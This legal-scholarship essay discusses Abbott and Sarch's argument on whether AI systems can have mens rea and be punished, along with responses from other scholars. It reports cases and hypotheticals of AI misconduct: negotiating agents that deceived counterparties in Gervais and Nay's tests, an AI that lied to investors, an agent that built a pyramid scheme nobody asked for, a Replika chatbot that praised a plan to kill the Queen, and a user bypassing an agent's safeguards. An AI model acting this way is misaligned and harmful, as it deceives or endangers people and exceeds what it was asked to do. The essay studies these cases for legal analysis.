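# Can an AI agent have mens rea? Abbott and Sarch on punishing artificial intelligence

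## The question: guilty minds, crimes by AI and the responsibility gap

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, legal scholars then at the University of Surrey, ask whether an AI system could itself be guilty of a crime and, if so, whether the state should punish it. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, a program written as an art project by the Swiss group !Mediengruppe Bitnik. It had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on a darknet market, a hidden website where people trade anonymously and often illegally. The sellers mailed the goods to a gallery in St Gallen, which displayed them. The purchases included ten Ecstasy pills, a scan of a Hungarian passport and a set of master keys.

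Abbott and Sarch date the drug purchase to 2015, but the pills had already reached the gallery by November 2014, when CoinDesk published *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014). On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor of St Gallen seized the work, citing the danger the drugs posed to third parties, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015). By April the authorities had destroyed the Ecstasy and returned everything else, and they took no action against the artists, according to Gorton's *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (2015). The authorities accepted that possessing the pills had been a reasonable way to start a public debate.

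This is a weak example of a crime by an AI, because the program was a Python script that picked items at random and a human had to type in the market's Captchas. The artists had also foreseen that it might buy drugs. CoinDesk reported that they consulted a lawyer before the opening, partly because gallery staff might end up in possession of illicit drugs. Abbott and Sarch admit that the case may be straightforward, and that American prosecutors could have charged whoever supplied the bitcoin or hosted the show. They use it as a base for variations. In one, strangers from around the world each wrote a bit of the code. In another, the developers built the program to buy necessities for college dorms from Amazon, and it learned from what users wrote that other sites were cheaper and that students take a broad view of what is necessary. If it then bought Ecstasy in a way that its developers could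 not reasonably have foreseen, it would no longer be obvious whom to charge.

Abbott and Sarch use "AI crime" for conduct by an AI that would be criminal if a natural person had done something similar. By AI they mean any machine that can do tasks which normally take human cognition, though they expressly exclude conscious machines. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project uses the term more narrowly, only for strategic conduct by systems that can pursue goals without constant human oversight. This definition excludes the random script from St Gallen.

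Abbott and Sarch think that a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI exists and that the usual quick objections to it fail. Two of the article's four parts build this case, but they ultimately reject it because they think less disruptive measures would bring substantially the same benefits: new offences for people who design or operate AI badly, possibly a Responsible Person whom the law designates to answer for each system, and wider civil liability. They therefore don't call for punishing AI, unlike the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who made the best-known call to do so and saw "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a corporation and convicting an AI.

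### What makes something a crime

Most crimes require a prohibited act and mens rea, the mental state specified in the crime's definition. Courts cannot observe a defendant's mental state directly, so they infer it from conduct and circumstances. This practice matters to whether a court could ever find intent or knowledge in software. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, sorts mental states into four levels. A driver who hits a pedestrian can illustrate them.

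- Purpose: the person acts in order to bring the result about. The driver aims the car at the pedestrian.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain of the result, whether or not they want it. The driver goes straight through a crowd to get away from somebody.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. The driver races past a school at closing time.
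- Negligence: the person is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have noticed it. The driver has missed every sign that there is a school.

Recklessness requires that the defendant noticed the risk, while negligence does not, and much of the dispute about AI depends on that difference. Criminal liability for negligence is controversial, and the theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan would abolish it. A few offences, mostly minor regulatory ones, carry strict liability, which requires no mens rea.

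The law also sorts people by their part in the crime. The principal commits it, while an accomplice helps or encourages the principal with the mental state that the law of complicity requires. According to *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers, in the United States this usually means wanting the crime to succeed, not merely knowing about it. The guide gives the example of FedEx, which the Justice Department indicted in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings. The department abandoned the case four days into the trial. Executives of Backpage, a website known for its prostitution ads, did much worse on a charge with a similar intent requirement, because the company had edited the ads and coached advertisers on getting past its own moderation. A developer who offers a general-purpose model to criminals and everybody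 else on the same terms looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

Complicity also requires that the other party be capable of committing a crime. If that party is not, the doctrine of innocent agency applies. For example, if an adult sends a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs, the child commits no offence and the adult is the principal, as if the adult had made the delivery. No legal system currently treats an AI as capable of crime, so a person who directs one to break the law is a principal rather than an accomplice.

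### The routes to a human defendant

To argue that the law has a gap, Abbott and Sarch go through the ways a prosecutor could attribute an AI's conduct to a person and look for a case that none of them covers. They concede at the outset that almost all AI crimes are "reducible", meaning that a court can trace them back to some person's culpable conduct.

Criminal responsibility is easiest to assign when a person deliberately uses an AI to commit a crime. A hacker who uses an AI to steal from bank accounts commits fraud or a computer crime, and the AI is only a tool, like a rock used to hit a neighbour.

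Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an AI to commit a crime can be held liable even if the AI is too independent to count as a tool. Abbott and Sarch are unsure how often prosecutors would need the doctrine, since the user of a mere tool is directly liable anyway. It becomes useful if a court regards the AI as autonomous enough to break the chain of causation between the human and the harm. The human must still intend, or at least know, that the AI will produce the prohibited result.

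Many people who deploy AI will intend no harm, but they could still be criminally liable for recklessness or negligence. A developer who releases a system despite seeing a substantial and unjustified risk that it will kill someone could be charged with reckless homicide. If the developer did not see the risk but a reasonable person would have, the charge could be negligent homicide, which is a lesser offense.

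The cases that Just Security collects suggest that this route is possible but difficult. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, and instead charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device. Prosecutors did succeed against Marjorie Knoller, who ignored warnings and about thirty incidents involving her two very large dogs and continued to walk them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and California's supreme court later held that the charge required awareness of endangering another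 person's life. Unlike Knoller, developers will usually be able to say that they had no warning of the particular harm.

Abbott and Sarch turn to constructive liability for harm that nobody could have foreseen. If hackers use an AI to drain a fund of currency and it unforeseeably shuts down an electrical grid, causing widespread harm, the hackers are guilty of theft or attempted theft. But they have a decent defence for the blackout, because crimes such as manslaughter require the harm to be at least a reasonably foreseeable type of consequence. A constructive liability offence requires mens rea for a base crime but not for a further result of that crime. Under felony murder, the standard example, a burglar who breaks into a seemingly empty house is guilty of murder if the owner is at home and dies of a heart attack. Felony murder might cover deaths from the blackout but not property damage,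 so Abbott and Sarch suggest a new offence, Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI.

Abbott and Sarch's justification for such offences fits the example badly. They rely on the legal theorist A. P. Simester, who defends constructive liability where the base crime typically carries a risk of the general type of harm that results. Burglary carries a risk that somebody gets hurt, but stealing currency does not typically carry a risk of blackouts, whatever software the thief uses. A legislature could still create the offence, but bad luck would account for more of the hackers' punishment than of the burglar's. In any case, there is somebody to charge, so there is no responsibility gap.

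### The Harvard Automated Shopper

Abbott and Sarch adapt the Random Darknet Shopper into a case meant to be one in which no person can be held responsible. Developers build an AI to buy class materials for incoming Harvard students. It trains on online student discussions of engineering projects, and from these it unforeseeably learns to buy radioactive material on the dark web and have it shipped to student housing, where students die. Abbott and Sarch stipulate that the programmers had only lawful aims, and that the programmers, the purchasers and Harvard all took reasonable care.

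Nobody used the program as a tool for killing or for buying contraband, so no one is liable for using it deliberately to commit a crime. Innocent agency doesn't apply because no one intended or knew what the AI would do. Recklessness requires someone to have been aware of the risk, and no one was. Negligence requires that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, which the stipulation rules out. Constructive liability requires a base crime, and buying textbooks by computer is not one. Abbott and Sarch call this a Hard AI Crime, an AI crime for which no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. It leaves no one to hold criminally liable, which is the responsibility gap, or what they call the "AI criminal gap".

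Abbott and Sarch reject two ways of closing the responsibility gap. The first is to make it a crime to develop any system that might foreseeably cause some serious harm, even if nobody could foresee the specific risk. They object that every technology carries some risk of harm, so most of the early developers of the internet would probably be guilty. The second is strict criminal liability for developers, which they reject because it would punish the innocent.

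The Harvard case depends almost entirely on the stipulation that the harm was unforeseeable. How foreseeable a harm is depends on how broadly one describes it. It is hard to predict that a shopping program would send radioactive material to a dormitory, but much easier to predict that a program that learns from student forums and has money to spend and an open choice of websites would sooner or later buy something dangerous. In the civil law of negligence, courts often use the broad description. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, illustrates this with a cleaning robot that injures an infant. The exact mechanism need not be foreseeable so long as the harm is a foreseeable risk of the activity, and with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". Criminal courts have reason to be stricter. Still, "dangerous purchases" is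 a far narrower description than "some serious harm", and a prosecutor who relied on it would not be threatening the early developers of the internet. The Harvard case shows that a Hard AI Crime is possible, but a real case would turn into a negligence case unless the facts were favourable.

### Irreducible conduct

A Hard AI Crime can involve human fault, unlike the Harvard example, in which every human behaves well. If the law cannot, or should not, pursue that fault, Abbott and Sarch call the AI's conduct irreducible, and they distinguish several grounds for doing so.

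Practical irreducibility means that tracing the harm to individuals would be unworkable. Thousands of people may have contributed informally to an open-source program, some of them long ago or far away. A system may have learned its behaviour from billions of data points drawn from many sources. Investigators might know what the system did but have no feasible way to work out whose contribution caused it.

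In cases of legal irreducibility, the harm can be traced to human conduct, but that conduct is too trivial to criminalise. For example, several people might each be slightly careless, and their lapses might combine to cause a disaster even though no single lapse created a substantial risk. In a related example, two expert programmers each write code for a self-driving car, and their code interacts in a way that makes the car deliberately hit people in striped shirts. If the interaction was not reasonably foreseeable, neither programmer was even slightly careless.

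Abbott and Sarch set aside enforcement problems, in which someone is culpable but the police cannot identify them, as when the person who wrote a computer virus stays anonymous. This is right for an argument about doctrine, because such problems exist without AI and don't show whether the law's categories are adequate. But it leaves out what is probably the larger source of unpunished harm. By one estimate that Abbott and Sarch cite, the chance of prosecution in the United States is 0.05% for a cyberattack, compared with 46% for a violent crime.

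### Whether a culpable human can always be found

A sceptic will reply that irreducible conduct is an illusion, because a thorough enough investigation of any harm by an AI will find a developer who skipped a test, a manager who set a foolish deadline or a user who ignored a warning. Philosophers have made the same objection to corporate guilt. When a company causes an oil spill, they argue, the blame can go to the person who did the safety checks, the designers of the safety protocol and the managers who wanted corners cut. If some guilt still seems to be left over for the company, that is because the investigation has not gone far enough.

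Abbott and Sarch answer that the sceptic has confused moral blame with legal culpability. In their sense, conduct is culpable if it shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects, and legislatures have good reasons not to criminalise all such conduct. To guarantee a human culprit for every harm, a legal system would have to criminalise momentary inattention, poor prioritising and being too uncritical of groupthink. Police would have to search the internal affairs of any organisation whose software went wrong, which would be invasive and invite abuse. A well-designed criminal law will therefore contain "culpability deficits", harms that the offences of individuals do not fully account for.

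Abbott and Sarch take the idea of a responsibility gap from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that corporations create "responsibility deficits". Each member of a group may be blamelessly ignorant, or under so much pressure that they are less responsible, while the group as a whole does something terrible. List and Pettit conclude that the group itself must be answerable. Abbott and Sarch think the sceptic's objection has, if anything, less force against AI than against companies, because a company consists of its people, whereas an AI can act more independently of its developers and less predictably.

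The reply succeeds against the claim that there is always a human to convict, and nobody should want a criminal code detailed enough to make that claim true. But the argument for punishing AI also needs there to be guilt that no human bears, and the reply shows only that some harms will end without a conviction. Abbott and Sarch partly concede this in a footnote on List and Pettit, where they wonder whether excusing the individuals might also reduce the total amount of blame. The Law Commission says more bluntly that people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, and that a gap calls for reform only if it is unsatisfactory given the purposes of imposing liability. The deaths at Harvard might just be a terrible accident. They would be more than that only if the AI itself acted culpably.

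### How wide the gap is

When Abbott and Sarch wrote, they knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crime, and they left the size of the responsibility gap as an empirical question. Lawyers have since had to consider AI agents, which plan and act over many steps with little supervision, and they disagree about whether these agents widen or narrow the gap.

Some expect the gap to grow. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, are sure that an agent will eventually break the criminal law, and they expect prosecutors and courts to struggle then with the mental states that most offences require. Just Security adds that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers, since they can seldom be said to have acted knowingly. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI handle all its communications with investors.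 The AI learns that false statements sell more, and no human reads the messages. English law makes it an offence to induce investment through statements that one knows to be false or is reckless about, but a company generally knows only what some relevant person in it knows, and here no person knew. Recklessness would require that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably, which the Commission thinks could also be hard to prove. Even so, the Commission treats liability gaps as a possibility, not a prediction.

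Nerantzi and Sartor (2025) confine the gap to a small class of cases. In *Crimes without criminals*, they sort harms by AI into easy, medium and hard cases, and find a culpability gap only in the hard ones, where no human planned the harm or could have foreseen it. But they expect the risk of such cases to rise as AI systems become more autonomous.

The strongest argument that the responsibility gap is narrowing comes from *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026). As people learn more about how agents behave, it becomes harder for anyone to claim surprise. In Gervais and Nay's tests, agents kept pursuing a goal through repeated obstacles, and negotiating agents deceived the other side to get better terms. A company that knows this and still deploys an agent in finance or health care without safeguards could be found reckless. Negligence would then be left for new industries and capabilities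 whose risks nobody has yet documented. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge, and Gervais and Nay suggest that a company's decision not to stress-test its agent in a high-risk setting may itself be evidence against the company. They reject guilt for the AI itself, arguing that punishment presupposes an entity that people can meaningfully blame.

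This argument is persuasive when applied to the Law Commission's example. By 2026 a company that lets a sales agent deal freely with investors, and never reads its messages, will struggle to claim that it hadn't considered the possibility of lying, and that year's incidents make the claim even harder to sustain. The argument is weaker for the Harvard Automated Shopper. Someone can know that agents are persistent and sometimes deceptive without being aware of a substantial risk of radioactive parcels. A court that treated general knowledge of AI's unpredictability as sufficient would come close to creating the catch-all offence that Abbott and Sarch reject. Gervais and Nay themselves call criminal law the "least tractable domain" for harm by AI, and want it kept as a backstop behind civil and regulatory measures.

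The gap is likely to be wider in international criminal law. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that international courts have generally required a high degree of mens rea. In one of his scenarios, a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and it destroys a school. A domestic prosecutor could easily call that reckless, but recklessness may not be enough before an international court. There is also a "problem of many hands", since programmers, engineers, companies, soldiers and politicians may all have shaped the system. Coco still agrees with the dominant view that responsibility should stay with the humans behind the machine.

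Most of this recent work therefore supports the view that the responsibility gap is narrow for ordinary domestic crimes, at least in theory. In practice, a prosecutor still has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt what a particular person at the company was aware of, which is hard when the software did the work and nobody was watching.

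## How a court could find intent or knowledge in an AI

A court would have to accept that a program can be culpable at all before it could decide whether the Harvard Automated Shopper acted culpably. Abbott and Sarch use the name "Eligibility Challenge" for the objection that a program can't be culpable, and they try to answer both a narrow and a broad version.

The narrow version is that no prosecutor could prove every element of most crimes against an AI, because they require purpose, knowledge or recklessness and a machine has no mental states. A conviction would then breach the principle of legality, which allows courts to convict only on proof of every element. The broad version is that an AI cannot be culpable, and criminal law exists to condemn culpable wrongdoing. Culpability requires a capacity to weigh reasons for and against an act. The defences of infancy and insanity exist for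 people who lack that capacity, and on this view an AI lacks it too.

Someone who answers the narrow version of the question by showing that software can have intentions must still answer the broad one by showing that it can be culpable. A five-year-old who hits a sibling may well intend to hurt, but no court would convict the child.

### Borrowing a mental state, or doing without one

Companies face the same objection, but courts still convict them. Under respondeat superior, a court attributes to the company the mental state of an employee who acted within the scope of the job and in the company's interest. The Model Penal Code is stricter and allows this only for senior officials. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court could likewise attribute the mental states of developers, owners or users to an AI. They admit that this is a legal fiction, but think it is compatible with the principle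 of legality if everybody knows about it in advance.

Respondeat superior works only if some human has a culpable mental state to attribute to the AI, and then the prosecutor can usually just charge the human. In a Hard AI Crime there is no such human. The programmers of the Harvard shopper wanted to buy class materials, so attributing their mental states to the program would make it innocent. Abbott and Sarch concede that respondeat superior probably won't work for these cases. They also suggest that a court could treat an AI as reckless if its developers were reckless in designing or testing it, but this fails for the same reason.

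A legislature could instead drop the mental element and create strict liability offences that only an AI can commit. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects to strict liability because it brands innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch think this objection is much weaker for AI, since an AI that isn't conscious has no obvious claim to protection under the desert constraint.

But even strict liability requires a voluntary act. The Model Penal Code excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep, and the philosopher Gideon Yaffe counts only movements "guided by conscious mental representations". Software without consciousness never acts voluntarily in Yaffe's sense. Abbott and Sarch reply that a legislature could abolish the requirement for AI, or could impose on AI systems a duty to avoid certain harms and punish the breach as an omission. A legislature could draft such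 a law, but it could also impose the same duty on a bull, so being able to draft it doesn't show that AI is a fit subject for punishment. Strict liability avoids the narrow challenge by removing mens rea from the offence, but it doesn't answer the broad one. Abbott and Sarch themselves worry that it would dilute the condemnation meant to make punishing AI worthwhile.

### Reading a mental state from behaviour

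Abbott and Sarch's remaining answer, and their most speculative, is to define mental states for AI directly. They need a conception of culpability that an AI could meet, to answer the broad challenge, and rules for finding each kind of mens rea, to answer the narrow one.

Abbott and Sarch define culpability as insufficient regard for interests the law protects, which depends on conduct. The law forbids people to act in ways inconsistent with giving those interests proper weight, but it does not require them to feel respect for others. A company can therefore be culpable if, for example, it learns through its employees that waste from its factory is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. It has shown insufficient regard, whatever any one employee felt. Abbott and Sarch think an AI could qualify in the same way if it has goals, some freedom to choose the means, and the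 ability to take account of human interests and legal requirements. If it then acts in a way that gives those interests too little weight, the law could deem it culpable.

The legal scholar Ying Hu sets a similar condition. She would hold a robot criminally liable only if it has "moral algorithms" (algorithms that make nontrivial, morally relevant decisions), can communicate those decisions to humans, and can act without immediate supervision. She also argues that sophisticated robots can be moral agents if companies can, whereas Abbott and Sarch claim only legal culpability. Both accounts have the awkward result that a system that cannot consider human interests cannot be culpable, however much harm it does. This is consistent with how the law treats small children, but it gives developers who fear that their AI will be convicted a reason to leave that capacity out.

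Abbott and Sarch draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman to explain how a court could find purpose in an AI. Somebody who intends an outcome guides their conduct towards it and adjusts when things go wrong. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian will steer towards them if they move aside, while a driver who merely foresees a collision will not. A court could ask whether the AI was monitoring its surroundings for ways to make the outcome more likely and would have changed its behaviour accordingly. Experts might have to explain how such systems work, but reading the code might not be necessary, just as juries infer a human's intentions without a brain scan.

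Experiments by Gervais and Nay suggest that current agents can pass this test. Gervais and Nay told an agent to build a working server with a login system, and over fifty trials they sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It tried other approaches, sometimes switching programming language, and it never replaced its objective with another, even when it gave up. Juries infer purpose in people from this pattern of behavior. However, the goal was harmless and came from the experimenters, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would pursue a harmful goal that nobody gave it, which a Hard AI Crime requires.

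Abbott and Sarch treat knowledge of a fact as a cluster of dispositions: to affirm the fact when asked, to revise plans on learning that it is doubtful, and otherwise to behave as if it were practically certain. An AI knows the fact if it has "enough" of these dispositions, but they don't say how many that is. This matters because an AI can have some of the dispositions without the others. For example, a language model might state a fact correctly when asked and then carry out a plan that ignores it.

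Abbott and Sarch treat recklessness as a lower-probability version of knowledge, in which the AI is aware of a substantial risk. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that under the Model Penal Code the risk must also be unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Whether a court should compare an AI with a person or with a reasonable algorithm is an open question. The risk is also harder to judge when the AI repeats the same conduct many times. A one-in-ten-thousand risk of injury per trip sounds acceptable, but over ten thousand trips it gives a 63% chance of at least one injury. A court would have to decide whether to judge the single trip or the policy of driving that way. Negligence requires a standard of care but no test for awareness.

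### The car that removes shadows

Abbott and Sarch test their account on a self-driving car that has learned to reduce the shadows on the street, since fewer shadows improve other measures of reliable driving. The car hits pedestrians because they cast shadows. The question is whether it hits them on purpose or only knowingly.

Abbott and Sarch suspect that the car hit the people on purpose, because hitting them was a means to its further goals. Somebody who kills a relative for the inheritance also wants only the money, but still kills on purpose. The defence would reply that the car needed only the shadow gone, and that a passing cloud would have done just as well as the collision. But the heir would also have been satisfied if the relative had handed over the money, and no court would accept that as a defence.

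Engineers could apply Bratman's test by putting the car on a track with a dummy that steps out of the way. If the car turns to follow the dummy, it is steering towards the collision, and a court would naturally find purpose. If it drives straight for a patch of shade and hits whatever is standing there, the collision is a side effect, and the car has at most knowledge. Both cars may do the same harm on the street, so the finding would depend on how the car behaves in situations that never arose. This is also true of human defendants, but engineers can put the car in those situations and observe what it does.

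### Other definitions of intent

Abbott and Sarch only sketch possible tests. Ashton, a computer scientist, tries to write definitions of intent that a programmer could use. The definitions come from criminal law, so that a developer's idea of intent has some chance of matching a court's.

Ashton's definitions depend on the system's own model of the world, so an agent that plants a bomb that cannot explode still intends the explosion if it puts the chance above zero. Intended results need not be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit has intended to hit. Ashton also covers oblique intent, which concerns side effects. In the standard example, somebody bombs a plane for the insurance money, not wanting the passengers to die but knowing that they will if the bomb goes off. In England a jury may find the intent for murder in such a case, while the Model Penal Code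 would call it knowledge. Earlier computer-science definitions never count side effects as intended, so under them the bomber did not intend the deaths. Ashton expects AI systems to do harm mostly through side effects, and notes that a court could find oblique intent without working out exactly what the system was aiming for. In England the shadow car's lawyers would therefore gain little by proving that the collision was a side effect if the car was virtually certain it would happen.

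One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent is much too broad. Direct intent normally requires that the agent aimed at the result, but Ashton also infers an aim whenever the agent could foresee the result and had an alternative less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this with the example of someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. But a driver who races past a school at closing time can also foresee a death and could have slowed down. Under this definition, the driver intended to kill, and almost all recklessness would count as intent. Abbott and Sarch's version avoids this problem by requiring the agent to guide its conduct towards the result.

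Two accounts by legal scholars are more optimistic. Hallevy sees no reason to withhold liability once an AI meets every element of an offence, "both external and internal". This is hard to dispute, but the question is whether an AI can meet the internal elements. The comparison with companies doesn't settle that, because a company has people whose mental states a court can use. Lagioia and Sartor, whose 2020 argument Ashton summarises, do address the question. They hold that an AI can perceive its environment, comprehend it and predict what will happen next, and that a program built with beliefs, desires and intentions can have sufficient mens rea for a crime. Such programs exist, but as Ashton notes, they belong to an older tradition of AI based on explicit logic. Recent systems learn from data and have no component labelled "intention" that an expert could identify.

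An English trial judge once told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton thinks intent is easier to find in algorithms, because investigators can look inside them. This is true of a planner that records the probability of each outcome. But Ashton admits that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions, and a court would still have to infer their intent from their behaviour.

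### Intent without a guilty machine

Other scholars think the law does not need these tests. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, say current AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do. They want the law to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and to hold the people who design and deploy it to a standard of reasonable care. Courts consider what a human defendant actually thought mainly to protect liberty, for example so that speakers don't censor themselves for fear of a mistaken prosecution. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

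This argument works well for defamation and copyright, the areas where Abbott and Sarch develop it and where the usual remedy is money. It is weaker for serious crimes. Punishment may not harm the program, but their scheme makes humans liable. If unreasonable design could make a developer guilty of an offence that normally requires purpose, the developer would lose a protection that every other defendant has. English law briefly had a similar rule for people. In 1960 the House of Lords held that defendants intend the natural consequences of their acts, but the law soon abandoned the rule because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

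Gervais and Nay accept that an AI's conduct can count as intentional for particular legal purposes, but they use this to hold the humans behind it liable. Their five factors are the system's autonomy, its persistence, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the company has deployed it. The first two are evidence of what a system was trying to do. The other three are reasons for wanting somebody to be liable, and opacity should count against a finding of criminal intent, since the prosecution has the burden of proof. Gervais and Nay seem to accept something like this, because they say a system might meet the threshold for intent in tort but not in criminal law. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems that lack legal personhood.

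Their best argument against finding an AI guilty is a comparison with animals. Dogs pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, so they would easily pass Bratman's test for intent. Yet the law generally puts the risk on the owner rather than looking for mens rea in the dog. Showing that an AI acted with purpose therefore cannot be enough to establish guilt. Abbott and Sarch can reply that a sophisticated AI can take account of legal requirements and a dog cannot, but then their case depends much more on the account of culpability than on the tests for intent.

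### When the AI would be the principal

If a legislature made AI systems capable of crime, an AI would be a principal when its own conduct met the definition of the offence and it had the required mens rea. The Harvard shopper would probably be the principal in an unlawful purchase. It chose the material and the seller, and if it would have found another seller when the first ran out, it bought on purpose.

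The mental state behind the deaths is harder to establish. Nothing suggests that the shopper would have changed its behaviour to make the deaths more likely, so it did not kill on purpose. To find knowledge or recklessness, a court would ask whether information about the danger would have changed the shopper's plans. If it would have carried on regardless, either it did not register the danger, which would mean it had no awareness, or it registered the danger and gave it no weight, which is close to the definition of recklessness. A jury can assume that a human adult understands that radiation kills, but it can't assume this of a shopping program, so the prosecutor would need other evidence of what the program had registered.

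Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people through online platforms to do physical work. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people to found a company and organise meetings, and generates a fringe religion to inspire the followers. The user, who never wanted a crime, returns weeks later and is shocked. Krook concludes that under current law the user, the developer and the AI all escape liability, and that the hired workers are liable only if they knew what they were doing. The conclusion about the developer is too hasty, because the developer may have been reckless or negligent.

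If the law treated the AI as capable of crime, its role would depend on what the workers knew. Workers who believed they were setting up an ordinary business would be innocent agents, and the AI would be the principal. Krook compares this to an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. If the workers understood the scheme and carried it out anyway, they would be principals, and the AI would be their accomplice.

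Krook's other four scenarios vary the humans involved: a user who deliberately bypasses an agent's safeguards to rob a bank, an anonymous user, several users who give instructions together, and a user who starts a team of agents that recruit further agents and people. Across the five scenarios Krook counts twenty outcomes. One is clear liability, ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no liability. Krook is counting parties rather than crimes, so an outcome of no liability does not always show a gap in the law. Five of the nine are for the AI itself, which no current law could convict, and an innocent worker also counts as no liability.

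A team of agents is the hardest scenario for the mens rea tests. Each agent might have only a fragment of the plan, as in a terrorist cell, so that none has the purpose or knowledge required for the whole crime. Courts have sometimes convicted a company by adding together what different employees knew. To do the same here, a court would have to treat the network of agents as a single defendant, even though the agents may come from rival companies.

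### Whether a chatbot could be an accomplice

An AI that only advises would be an accomplice at most, and under the Model Penal Code an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence, not just knowledge of it. The US Supreme Court came close to blurring this distinction in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal in which somebody fired a gun. It held that an accomplice to the armed offence must have known early enough to walk away that a confederate would carry a gun. Somebody who actively takes part with full knowledge therefore counts as intending the crime. But the Court did not decide whether the same applies to a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use it.

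A chatbot that answers separate questions does not even have the shopkeeper's knowledge. Krook mentions the man who asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona before he blew up a Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Unless he revealed his plan, ChatGPT had no basis for being practically certain of a crime. If a user states the plan and the chatbot keeps helping, it may have knowledge.

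Purpose requires more, as the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows. Chail told a Replika companion chatbot about a plan to kill the Queen, and it called the plan "very wise". When Chail doubted that the plan was possible, the chatbot reassured him. Police later arrested Chail, who had a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts accept very slight encouragement. But English law also requires an intention to encourage the crime. One way to apply Bratman's test is to ask what the chatbot would have written if Chail had decided to give up. If it would have called that wise too, it was disposed to agree with Chail and did not have anyone's death as its purpose.

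An agent that carries out a plan, by contrast, can act with purpose under Bratman's test. Suppose that it books the van for a bank robbery, finds that the bank has changed its locks, and looks for somebody to teach the user about the new ones. It is adjusting its conduct to make the robbery succeed. That is purpose even if the agent would have worked just as hard on a birthday party, just as a hired killer kills on purpose even if he doesn't care who the victim is. So the more capable and obedient the agent, the more easily it would count as an accomplice. A legislature that adopted these tests without Abbott and Sarch's requirement of culpability would make accomplices of ordinary assistants whose only fault was to do as their users told them.

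### Humans who help an AI

Suppose an AI agent starts a fraud that nobody asked for, and a stranger notices and lends it a bank account. The stranger is not an accomplice because, as Ashton explains, an accomplice's liability depends on someone else's crime, and what the AI does is not a crime. The doctrine of innocent agency may not make the stranger liable for the fraud either, because the stranger did not cause it and only helped once it was under way. The stranger may still have committed another offence, such as money laundering.

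This gap is real but small. Recognising crimes by AI would close it but would also complicate cases that are now easy. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty targets, with Claude doing most of the work. Under current law the hackers are principals, whether a court regards Claude as a tool or as an innocent agent. If Claude could itself commit the crime, it would be the principal and the hackers its accomplices, and their lawyers could argue about what Claude intended. A legislature could deal with the stranger more simply by making it an offence to knowingly help an AI do something that would be criminal if a person did it.

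## Whether punishing an AI could be justified

Even if a court could find that the Harvard Automated Shopper acted culpably, the state would need a good reason to punish it. Abbott and Sarch apply a three-part test that they think most theorists of punishment would accept. First, punishment must bring benefits, mainly by reducing harm. Second, it must respect limits set by justice, above all the desert constraint, which forbids punishing people more than their culpability deserves. For example, a state may not execute jaywalkers, even if this would save lives by deterring others. Third, punishment must be better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. Abbott and Sarch think punishing AI could pass the first two parts but fails the third.

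### Deterrence

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that deterrence only works on agents who can see that their own choices resemble those that got others punished. Abbott and Sarch accept that AI as currently built probably can't do this, but reply that punishing it would deter humans. If a court orders an AI destroyed, its owners lose the income from it, and other developers, owners and users have a reason to be more careful. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly argued that punishing insane people, who may not respond to threats, could still deter sane people who hope to fake insanity.

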